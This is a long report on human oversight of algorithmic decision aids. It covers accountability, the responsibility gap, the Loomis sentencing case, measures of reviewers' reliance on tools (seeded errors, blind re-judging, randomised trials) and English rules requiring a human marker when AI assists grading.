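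A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Only students who were not held accountable made more identification errors with the less reliable aid. This suggests that accountability helps most when the aid is unreliable. However, the experiment had two levels of reliability and two of accountability, so each group had only about 13 students.

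Accountability can also make decisions worse. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that people often work harder and decide better when they are accountable, but may decide worse when they try to guess what someone else would prefer. If a tutor answers to a dean who championed the software, she may learn to agree with the software. It is harder for her to tailor her decision to a reviewer whose opinion of the case she cannot guess.

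Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that weakens the user's sense of accountability. A tutor who drags a row of numbers into a "reject" folder may feel less responsible than one who has to sign a letter to a named person. A thesis by Wilkins found surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation, so a university should treat all of this as a reason to test its own arrangements.

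### The responsibility gap

Holding someone accountable seems fair only if they had some control over what happened. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn undermine this condition. His argument runs:

1. People have traditionally held the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does.
2. The maker and operator of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict how it will behave.
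3. They therefore cannot fairly be responsible or liable for its behaviour.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines. That left society with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

One reply is that people can be responsible for using something unpredictable. The software's maker may be unable to foresee that it will give this applicant a score of 41, but can measure how often it is wrong about applicants with incomplete transcripts. Similarly, a drug company may be unable to tell which patient will have a rare reaction, but it knows roughly how many will. On this view, the university takes on responsibility when it decides to use the software, before any applicant has a score.

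The size of the gap also depends on how much control people keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias's claim as a matter of degree, with people becoming less responsible as they lose the ability to control or intervene. A tutor who can read the file and reject the suggestion keeps considerable control over each decision, even if she does not know how the software works.

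A further reply separates blame from other kinds of responsibility. Blame requires some fault, such as carelessness, but a person or institution can have a duty to explain and correct a decision without being at fault. If the maker tested the software well, the university trained its staff, the tutor read the file and the decision was still wrong, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the university can still apologise and offer the applicant a place. Even with these replies, there may be nobody to blame for a wrong decision, and someone seriously harmed by it may find an apology and a correction inadequate.

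### The moral crumple zone

In practice, when responsibility is unclear, people may blame whoever was closest to the failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The design of the controls also kept each pilot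 from feeling what the other was doing.

Elish accepts that the pilots should have been able to recover. But they had flown mostly in aircraft that left them little to do by hand, and Airbus had already begun to replace sensors of this type because of icing. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. The rules for certifying autopilots encourage this focus. Under them, an autopilot that hands over control with the specified warning time has worked correctly, so if the handover goes badly, the failure can only be the pilot's.

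Early headlines blamed human error for the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators did make it worse by shutting off cooling pumps, but the control room gave them no direct reading of the water level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer rather than the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. Lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish points out that these accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. She expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents.

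A wrongly refused application is usually discovered late, if at all, which makes it more like the Therac-25 case. A decision record puts the tutor's name beside each mistake, which makes her easy to blame. To be fair to her, the university should also record what it contributed, such as how many files it gave her that day and which of the software's faults it had told her about.

### Dividing the responsibility

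Each party should answer for what it could find out and change. For the admissions software, this gives the following division:

| Party | What it controls | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Tool maker | How the software works and what buyers learn about it | Testing it, disclosing its known weaknesses and fixing reported faults |
| University | The choice of software, and the tutors' workload, training and authority | Whether the software suits the decision, whether tutors can really disagree with it, and correcting mistakes |
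| Admissions tutor | Her reading and judgement of each file | Considering the evidence, recording her real reasons and reporting faults she notices |

Suppose the software gives low scores to applicants whose schools don't report individual subjects. If the maker hid this, it deserves most of the blame. If the maker told the university but the university never told the tutors, the university deserves most of the blame. A tutor who knew about the problem and refused such an applicant without looking for other evidence is also at fault.

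The applicant shouldn't have to work out which of these happened before anyone helps her. The university made the decision about her, so it should correct the mistake first and settle the blame with its supplier afterwards. To do this, it needs a contract that gives it access to the software's logs and test results. Without them it may end up like the banks in the SCHUFA case, which could not explain the scores they used.

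### State v. Loomis

Even a detailed record may not show how much a score affected a decision. One example is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court sentencing case that Green criticises. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent.

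The judge received a background report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, which rate the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He imposed consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, the first six in prison.

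Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret. He also objected that the score was based on group data and took his gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It pointed out that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, including how many times police had arrested him. He could therefore correct errors in those answers, but not in how the formula weighted them.

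The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS within limits. They may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It may help them judge whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the determinative factor. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every background report with a COMPAS score has to carry written cautions, including that:

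- the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies suggest that the tool may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing

The court then had to decide whether the score had been determinative in Loomis's sentencing. At a later hearing, the trial judge said that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same". The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight.

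The judge may well have been sincere, but he could not know whether what he said was true. Like a teacher who sees the suggested mark first, he had no earlier judgement of his own to compare with his final one.

Requiring independent reasons doesn't reveal whether the score affected the sentence either. The maximum was 17 and a half years, and Loomis's record could presumably have supported a range of sentences below that. The judge could have cited the same crimes and history for eight years without the score as for eleven years with it. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. That suggests the sentence was defensible, but it doesn't show that the score had no effect.

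The judge also said the score reinforced what he had already concluded from Loomis's history. But COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, so he may have counted the same arrests twice.

Two justices tried to make the limit clearer. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. The distinction is real, but an outsider can't tell which of the two a judge has done. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to explain on the record the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses in each case. That would give an appeal court more to examine, though a judge could carefully describe the tool's weaknesses and still be influenced by it. According to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin expected a high score to make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal, whatever the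 court instructed.

The judge would provide better evidence by writing down a provisional sentence before looking at the score. If he then raised it from eight years to eleven, he would have to explain the extra three.

### What the affected person is owed

Loomis at least knew about the score and had a lawyer to challenge it, but most applicants refused by a university have neither advantage. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that research on human oversight usually focuses on the person using the AI, and argues that whether that person exercises sound judgement is not the only question. An applicant can't see the tutor's judgement, so she needs a way to test it.

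The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) lists safeguards that British law provides, including information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. But these apply only to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An applicant whose file the tutor read properly has no right to them under these rules, even if the software misled the tutor. A university that wants people to be able to trust its decisions should offer these safeguards whether or not a person was meaningfully involved.

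*Notice* should come before the decision, while the applicant can still act on it. It could be as short as "Software scores your transcript. A tutor reads every application and decides." The university must make sure the second sentence is true.

*Usable reasons* give the applicant something she can correct or dispute, such as "We found no evidence that you have studied calculus, which the course assumes," rather than a general statement like "We had many strong applicants."

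*A chance to add facts* matters because the file may be incomplete. Perhaps the applicant took calculus at an evening college and her school's transcript left it out. The software would have had no record of the course, and even the most careful tutor could not have known about it. The university should give her a deadline for sending the certificate and keep a place open until then.

*Independent review* requires someone who has not already settled on the first result. Suppose a second tutor would score the application at 64 on her own, enough for a place, but sees the software's 41 first. If she gives it a weight of 0.44, as the pathologists in Rosbach's study gave their AI's predictions, she arrives at

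64 − 0.44 × (64 − 41) = 53.9

and the applicant loses an appeal that she should have won.

The second tutor should therefore read the file and the new certificate without seeing the software's score or the first tutor's reasons, and enter her own view. She should open the first record only after that, to respond to the applicant's complaint about it. She will guess that the first answer was a refusal, since people rarely appeal against an offer. The university can make this harder to guess by mixing appeals with new applications, so that she doesn't know which kind of file she is reading until she has judged it.

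## Measuring whether people are really deciding

In a British government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they checked the tool's outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. The employers in the ICO's recruitment study thought their managers were making the decisions, but many of these employers were probably wrong. An organisation has to look at the decisions themselves to find out whether people are making them.

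### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate, the share of cases in which the decision differs from the tool's suggestion, is the easiest figure to collect. A rate near zero, such as the 0.58% at Poland's job centres, looks suspicious. But the rate doesn't show whether the reviewer overrides the right suggestions.

Suppose a university's admissions software suggests "admit" or "refuse" for 1,000 applications and is right about 950 of them. Reviewer A overrides 30 suggestions, of which 20 were wrong and 10 were right. She ends up with

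950 + 20 − 10 = 960 correct decisions, or 96.0%

Reviewer B also overrides 30 suggestions but picks them at random. Since only 5% of the suggestions are wrong, on average she corrects 1.5 errors and spoils 28.5 correct suggestions:

950 + 1.5 − 28.5 = 923 correct decisions, or 92.3%

Both reviewers have an override rate of 3%. A improves on the software's 95.0%, while B would have done better by accepting everything. If the university required a minimum override rate as proof that its staff were deciding, it might only get more overrides like B's. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, and recommends looking at reviewers' reasons, the time they spend and individual cases as well.

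### Appropriate reliance

To tell A from B, the university has to separate the cases in which the software was right from those in which it was wrong. These are A's results:

| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts it | 940 | 30 |
| A overrides it | 10 | 20 |

A relies on the AI appropriately when she accepts a right suggestion (940 cases) or overrides a wrong one (20 cases). She over-relies on it when she accepts a wrong suggestion (30 cases) and under-relies on it when she rejects a right one (10 cases). She accepts 98.9% of right suggestions and 60% of wrong ones. B accepts 97% of both, which shows that she cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

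Catching 40% of the errors, as A does, is not unusual. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants correctly overrode 40.0% of wrong advice when it came without explanations and 37.7% when it came with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow a tool from how well they distinguish good advice from bad. It also compares their results with the best anyone could achieve by combining their own judgement with the tool's.

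That comparison requires knowing what the reviewer would have decided alone. If A records her own view before she sees the suggestion, the university might get these figures:

| A's first view | Suggestion | Cases | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 870 | 870 |
| Wrong | Right | 80 | 70 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 25 | 0 |

Researchers use several measures based on records like these:

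- **Switch fraction** is how often she adopts the suggestion when it contradicts her first view. A does so in 75 of 105 cases, or 71%.
- **Relative AI reliance** is how often she switches when she was wrong and the tool was right: 70 of 80 cases, or 88%.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often she keeps her view when she was right and the tool was wrong: 20 of 25 cases, or 80%.
- **Accuracy with initial disagreement** is how often she ends up right when she and the tool first disagreed: 90 of 105 cases, or 86%.

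All of these measures leave out cases where her first view matched the suggestion because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) points out, initial agreement is not a clear sign of reliance. For numerical judgements such as marks, Ibrahim and colleagues list the weight of advice as the equivalent of the switch fraction. Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used relative AI reliance, nine used relative self-reliance and 16 used plain accuracy.

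The first views also show why A missed 30 errors. In 25 of those cases, she had made the same mistake before she saw the suggestion. In the other five, she changed a right answer to match the software's wrong one. Protecting her from automation bias would therefore help her catch at most five of the errors. To catch the other 25, she needs to get better at judging applications.

### Time per case and agreement

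The easiest test uses times that the software already logs. If a tutor needs 20 minutes to read a file and decides in 40 seconds, she cannot have read it. A long time is much weaker evidence that she did, because she may have left the file open while doing something else.

An average review time can hide files that got little attention. A tutor who spends 20 minutes on each of ten files and two minutes on each of ten others averages 11 minutes, which may look acceptable. The university should look at the whole range of review times. It should also compare the times for files the software suggested refusing with those for files it suggested admitting, since the ICO found that low-scoring job candidates got less attention.

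The next easiest test is to split agreement by whether the tool was right, as in A's table. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a tool and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Splitting agreement by correctness makes this check fairer to reviewers whose tool is nearly always right.

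It is hard to find out when the tool was wrong. The university may learn of errors from successful appeals, but many applicants don't appeal, sometimes because they fear that complaining will count against them, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes. Reviewers also missed the errors that appeals reveal, so a sample of only those errors would make the reviewers look worse than they are.

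### Judging a sample again without the tool

For a fairer sample, the university can use blind re-judging, in which it picks past files at random and has other tutors judge them without seeing the software's suggestion or the original decision.

Suppose the original tutors agreed with the software on 194 of 200 files, or 97%, and the blind tutors reached the software's answer on 170, or 85%. The difference of 12 percentage points is an estimate of how much the suggestions influenced the original decisions. To find out whether that influence was good or bad, a panel would have to study the files on which the two groups disagreed. Some tutors should also read the same files as each other, because two people working alone will sometimes disagree for reasons unrelated to the software.

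At 20 minutes a file, re-judging 200 files takes about 67 hours, before the panel starts work.

The original reviewer can also judge a case twice if enough time passes in between for her to forget it, such as the two weeks in the pathology experiment. Rosbach and colleagues compare their 7% rate of correct judgements overturned by wrong advice with rates of 6% to 11% in earlier studies in other medical fields.

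Regular blind judging can also show whether reviewers are losing their skill. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose this measure:

drift rate = change in accuracy without AI ÷ time between tests

If a tutor gets 45 of 50 files right in September and 42 of 50 in March, her accuracy has fallen by six percentage points in six months, a drift rate of −1 point a month. But a difference of three files could easily be chance. Di Santi and Florida have tried their measures only in a computer simulation, so nobody knows yet how useful they are with real reviewers.

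### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong suggestion that an organisation puts in a test caseload to see whether reviewers catch it. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, the organisation would have to check about 400 ordinary files to find 20 errors. With seeding, it can add the 20 errors itself and know where they are. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit guidance, lists a form of this as an option, in which "mystery shopping" exercises give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

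Seeded errors should resemble the tool's real mistakes. Tutors will easily notice a score of 5 out of 100 for an outstanding applicant, so catching it is little evidence of how they handle less obvious errors. The test should include wrong offers, wrong refusals and problems the tool fails to flag. Most suggestions should still be correct, because a tutor who finds an error in every third file will start checking more carefully than usual. Including correct suggestions also makes it possible to count how many she wrongly changes.

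Suppose the tutors catch 8 of 20 seeded errors. The best estimate of their catch rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. The university can conclude that the tutors miss a substantial share of errors, but not that they miss more than half.

| Seeded errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 19% to 64% |
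| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 30% to 50% |

If the tutors catch 8 of 20 before a training course and 12 of 20 after it, the improvement could be luck. A small test is more useful when the result is extreme. For example, tutors who catch none of 20 are almost certainly missing most errors. The intervals are also valid only if each seeded error is an independent test. If two tutors review all 20, the result may reflect how those two perform more than how the admissions office performs.

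Planting errors in live cases can harm real people. If the university put 20 wrong refusals into live files and tutors caught 40% of them, 12 applicants would lose places they deserved. The university should use closed or invented files instead. If it mixes these into the ordinary queue, the software must stop any result from taking effect.

A child-protection worker who spends 20 minutes on an invented test case has 20 minutes less for a real child. Staff should know that some files are tests, but not which ones, and managers shouldn't discipline anyone over a handful of missed errors.

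### An accidental test at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault once produced something like a seeded test in live cases. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report's risk from 1 to 20. The tool sometimes received wrong inputs, such as zeros in place of a family's real history, so it showed some wrong scores.

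*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) is the Allegheny evaluation that Green cites. It recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done, using data on 11,802 reports.

The workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. The displayed scores were similar, so the workers must have been using other information. The county went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low and in 15% of the other investigated cases, which suggests the workers had good reasons to investigate the cases with low scores.

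Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one. They investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. For lower scores, there was no clear sign that workers noticed when the tool overestimated the risk.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that being able to hear the call and look up the family's records themselves helped the workers. The workers had also learned to decide without a score, so staff who joined later might do less well.

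The study has weaknesses as a test of human judgement. The "correct" score is only what the same model would have produced with the right inputs, and it may be wrong about the child. Most of the errors were small. Some scores also differed because the records changed after the call, for example when someone identified a different adult as the perpetrator. If investigations led to some of those changes, the study would overstate the workers' skill, although De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that such changes affected the scores as much as the fault did. They also point out that repeating the study as a randomised trial would be unethical, because researchers would have to give workers wrong scores about real children.

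### Random assignment and the Dane County trial

A more acceptable experiment shows reviewers the tool's real suggestion in a random half of cases and withholds it in the rest. Any difference between the two groups beyond chance then comes from the tool. Nobody sees a false suggestion, and withholding the real one is fair as long as nobody knows whether it helps. This test takes the most work because detecting small improvements requires many cases. The university would need about 6,700 applications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 95% to 96%.

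Researchers ran a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risks that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and flags a raised risk of violence. A separate formula turns the scores and flag into a recommendation. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), court staff gave the judge the scores and recommendation only when the case number ended in an even digit.

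*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's decisions with and without an assessment's recommendation. In the 1,891 cases from the first year, the judge chose a signature bond 705 times with the assessment and 705 times without it, in groups of almost the same size. The decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge had seen it and in 69.9% when the judge had not. Most of the agreement in the first group would have happened anyway, so an auditor with only the 75.5% figure might overestimate how often the judge was following the tool.

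It is harder to measure whether the decisions improved. When a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The university has the same problem with applicants it refuses.

Random assignment still makes a comparison possible. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and an unknown number *N* in each would cause no trouble on a signature bond. The judge gives a signature bond to 610 of these *N* people with the tool and 600 without it. The judge therefore requires bail needlessly in *N* − 610 cases with the tool and *N* − 600 without it. Random assignment makes *N* about the same in both groups, so the tool prevents about ten needless bail decisions whatever *N* is.

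Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy and no sign that the judge was overriding the right recommendations. But following every recommendation would have been worse, mainly because more people would have faced cash bail needlessly.

The final report on the full trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found a clearer effect on decisions. Among people with a high score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the court had the assessment, compared with 58% when it did not. In the group with the assessment, 28% of people went on to commit a new offence, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

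Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The scores separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, and cash bail itself made little difference to how people behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. More careful review could not have solved either problem. The result also fits the conclusion of Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

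### When there is no agreed right answer

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted cash bail as correct if the person would have missed court or offended if released on a signature bond. Requiring bail from someone who would offend either way therefore counts as correct, even though the bail did not prevent the offense.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using 9,855 cases from a related trial in Utah. It distinguishes people who would not offend with or without bail, those who would offend with or without it, those whom bail would stop from offending, and those whom it would cause to offend. It then varies how much harm it assigns to bail, a new offence and unnecessary bail.

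Utah's judges were harsher than the tool. They required cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when they had not seen the recommendation, and in 46.1% when they had. The more harmful Imai and colleagues assumed bail to be, the better the decisions made with the tool looked. Under other assumptions about that harm, the data did not show whether decisions were better with or without the tool. People who agree on the trial's results can therefore disagree about whether the tool helped, because they differ on how harmful bail is.

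The same is true of Reviewer A. Suppose her 20 corrections kept out applicants who would have failed the course, and her 10 mistakes were wrongful refusals. If the university considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful offer, her overrides did more harm than good, by 30 to 20, even though they raised her accuracy.

No later event shows what mark an essay should have received, and good markers often differ by a few points. If a teacher changes a suggested 58 to 61, nobody can be certain whether she corrected an error or made one. Raees and Papangelis point out that text from generative AI often has no single correct version either, and that researchers have done little to develop measures for it.

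One solution is to seed only errors that everyone would recognise, such as a comment that an essay has no conclusion when it has one. Another is to test whether the suggestion changes the mark, which doesn't require a right answer. The school takes some old essays and shows half the teachers a suggested mark of 58 and the other half 65, at random. Then

pull of the suggestion = difference between the average marks ÷ difference between the suggestions

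If the teachers who saw a suggested mark of 58 give an average of 60 and those who saw 65 give an average of 63.5, the pull is 3.5 ÷ 7, or 0.5. This measure is similar to the weight of advice, but teachers don't have to record a mark before they see the suggestion.

### Acting on the results

Before testing, an organisation should decide which results would make it act, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain away a bad one. The table suggests a response to each result.

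| Result | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers take much less time than reading requires | Too many cases | Redesign: reduce the caseload or automate some decisions openly |
| Reviewers abandon right answers after seeing the suggestion | The suggestion influences them too much | Redesign: change when or how they see it |
| Reviewers make the same mistakes without the tool | They don't know the subject well enough | Retrain |
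| Reviewers reject many correct suggestions | They don't know when the tool is reliable | Retrain |
| A large trial finds no improvement with the tool | The tool adds nothing to the decisions | Withdraw it, unless it saves time without making anyone worse off |
| Reviewers miss serious errors that mostly affect one group | Review doesn't protect that group | Withdraw it and recheck past decisions |

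*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) and the EDPS checklist both recommend that retraining include practice on cases where the tool is known to be wrong. If one reviewer does much worse than her colleagues, the ICO expects the organisation to have a way to review her decisions again.

Reviewer B needs a different response because she makes the software's decisions worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as reducing the frequency and severity of harm, including harm the human reviewer introduces. If retraining doesn't help B, the university could give the files to someone else or have her judge them without the software. It could also automate the decisions openly if the law allows it and they don't need a person's judgement.

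How much evidence the university needs depends on what it plans to do. A result of 8 caught out of 20 seeded errors justifies looking for a better procedure, but not ranking one tutor above another. If the errors could seriously harm people, the university should suspend the tool while it collects more evidence, since keeping it running until 100 seeded errors have been tested would leave applicants exposed.

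## Marking and grading with AI

Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, requires a person's judgement in marking. The roughly 240 awarding organisations it oversees, including the exam boards, together issue about 11 million certificates a year. In September 2023 Ofqual told all of them that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations.

### Why the marker must be a person

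The rule rests partly on how Ofqual defines an assessor. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* gives the definition as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", which excludes software however well it marks. Ofqual (2024) added that bias, mistakes and a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair, though better software might fix those problems.

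Ofqual does not count a program as AI if experts set all its marking rules and it cannot adapt beyond them, so some computer marking is still allowed, such as scoring multiple-choice papers.

In January 2026, Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for quality assurance and marker training, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It updated its AI policy that July. According to RM's *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment*, the update covers AI in marking, exam delivery and exam design. It puts more emphasis on innovation, but in its announcement, reposted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, Ofqual described its regulatory approach as unchanged.

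Teachers who mark coursework must also follow the common rules that the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ) issues for exam boards. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) allows schools to let teachers use AI to help them mark, but a human assessor must still review all of the work, determine the mark regardless of the tool's result, and remain responsible for it. A teacher who skims an essay and accepts the tool's suggested mark breaks these rules.

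In November 2026, the permission for teachers to use AI chatbots in marking caused a public row. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a London school, called it preposterous, according to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*. He objected that teachers had no training in marking with AI, that they could use any chatbot they liked, and that nobody had shown that general chatbots mark fairly. JCQ replied that AI must never be the "sole or primary" means of marking.

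The word "primary" is stricter than "sole" but vaguer. If the tool marks thirty essays and the teacher then reads them all and changes two marks, the tool is not the sole marker. It might be the primary one, depending on whether "primary" means marking first or settling the result. JCQ's written rule is clearer because it depends on whether the teacher read all the work and determined the mark.

### The 2020 grades

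England tried awarding A-level grades by formula in 2020, when Covid-19 forced the cancellation of exams. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. For larger groups, Ofqual then set the predictions aside and used a statistical model to work out how many of each grade the school should get. The model used the school's past results, adjusted for how the 2020 students had done in earlier exams. Ofqual gave out the grades in rank order.

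Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Students protested, and within days they could keep their teachers' grades if those were higher.

The model was not AI and did not mark any work. But although thousands of teachers had taken part, nobody had decided that a particular student deserved a B. An outstanding student at a school with no history of top grades was unlikely to get one, whatever her teacher thought of her work.

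### What a marker judges

How much judgement a mark needs depends on the question. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper Ofqual published in January 2026, Williamson points out that for a multiple-choice question, examiners do their thinking when they write the question and the answer key. For an essay, the marker has to use judgement while reading. The marker usually decides which of several written level descriptions fits the essay best, then picks a mark within the range for that level.

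Suppose the mark scheme for the history essay contains these two levels:

- 50–59: a clear argument, with some claims unsupported
- 60–69: a sustained argument, mostly supported by specific evidence

A teacher who gives 66 and a tool that gives 58 then disagree mainly about which description fits.

Williamson argues that no current AI exercises academic judgement, which she treats as thinking about someone else's thinking. In her view, the software calculates a mark without understanding the essay. This is the weakest part of the case for human markers, because it depends on a disputed idea of understanding and much of the research she cites was done on models that companies have since replaced.

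Her point that nobody can fully explain why a language model gives a particular mark is stronger, but it is also limited because, as she acknowledges, people cannot fully and faithfully explain how they reach decisions either. A teacher can still answer a student's questions, and the school can hold the teacher to those answers.

### Why agreement with examiners is not enough

The usual way to test marking software is to compare its marks with those of human examiners. Williamson warns that close agreement does not by itself make the marks valid. Marks are valid if they measure what the qualification is supposed to measure.

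One reason is that a tool can match examiners' marks by rewarding length, which works until students discover it and start padding their essays.

It also matters which essays the tool and the examiners disagree on. A tool might come within five marks of the examiners on 90 essays out of 100. If the other ten have nothing in common, the tool is somewhat unreliable. But if all ten take an unusual form, like the dialogue between two historians, the tool can't mark that kind of essay, and the 90% figure doesn't show this.

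The examiners' marks are also an imperfect standard. Several marks may be legitimate for the same essay, but researchers often treat the most senior examiner's mark as definitive. A tool trained on ordinary examiners' marks can learn their mistakes along with their skill. If a tool is meant to mark better than they do, its marks will sometimes have to differ from theirs.

Williamson therefore wants other kinds of evidence, such as how the tool's marks relate to students' results elsewhere and how using it affects what students learn. The tool needs more evidence the more its mark counts, so a tool that is the sole marker needs the most, and one that only prompts a second look needs less.

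This evidence is hard to collect for English exams. Boards write new questions for each session and rarely try them out first, so there are few marked answers to test a tool on. A generative model may give the same essay different marks at different times, and its supplier may update it without saying so. Most answers are also handwritten. Software that transcribes them with a language model may correct a spelling mistake or replace an odd word with a more likely one, so the tool marks a slightly different essay from the one the student wrote.

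### Accuracy for different groups

An accurate average can conceal unfairness between groups. Suppose 100 students take an exam. The tool marks 80 of them one point higher than the examiners do, and the other 20 four points lower. The average difference is

(80 × 1 − 20 × 4) ÷ 100 = 0

but the smaller group is five points worse off relative to the larger one.

Johnson and Zhang, whose work Williamson describes, look for this by comparing the gap between automated and human marks across demographic groups, with and without adjusting for how well human markers judged the students to write. Sir Ian Bauckham (2026), Ofqual's chief regulator, quotes their finding in *Ofqual boss* that a scoring algorithm "appeared to be treating different race/ethnicity groups differently". He uses the study to argue that a black box can hide systematic unfairness.

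One finding like this doesn't show that every tool is biased, or in which direction. The method also takes human marks as the standard, so it would miss a prejudice that the tool and the examiners share. A school could check for such a prejudice by having teachers mark a sample of work with names and other identifying details removed.

### Who decides, and how much time it saves

Exam boards and schools can combine people and software in several ways. The table compares them for thirty essays that take five minutes each to read. It assumes that six essays need extra attention, either because the tool's mark is far from the teacher's or because the tool's confidence is low, and that a second look takes three minutes.

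| Design | Who decides the mark | Teacher's time |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher marks alone | The teacher | 150 minutes |
| AI marks first, teacher reviews every essay | The teacher if she reads them; otherwise the software | 150 minutes |
| AI is second marker, and large gaps prompt another look | The teacher | 168 minutes |
| AI checks markers for unusual patterns | The teacher | 150 minutes, plus a senior marker's checks |
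| AI marks, teacher marks only low-confidence essays | The software for 24, the teacher for six | 30 minutes |

**AI as first marker.** Williamson sees no gain in efficiency from having AI mark first if a person then reviews every response properly. Williamson also warns that reviewers may anchor on the AI's mark or review it uncritically.

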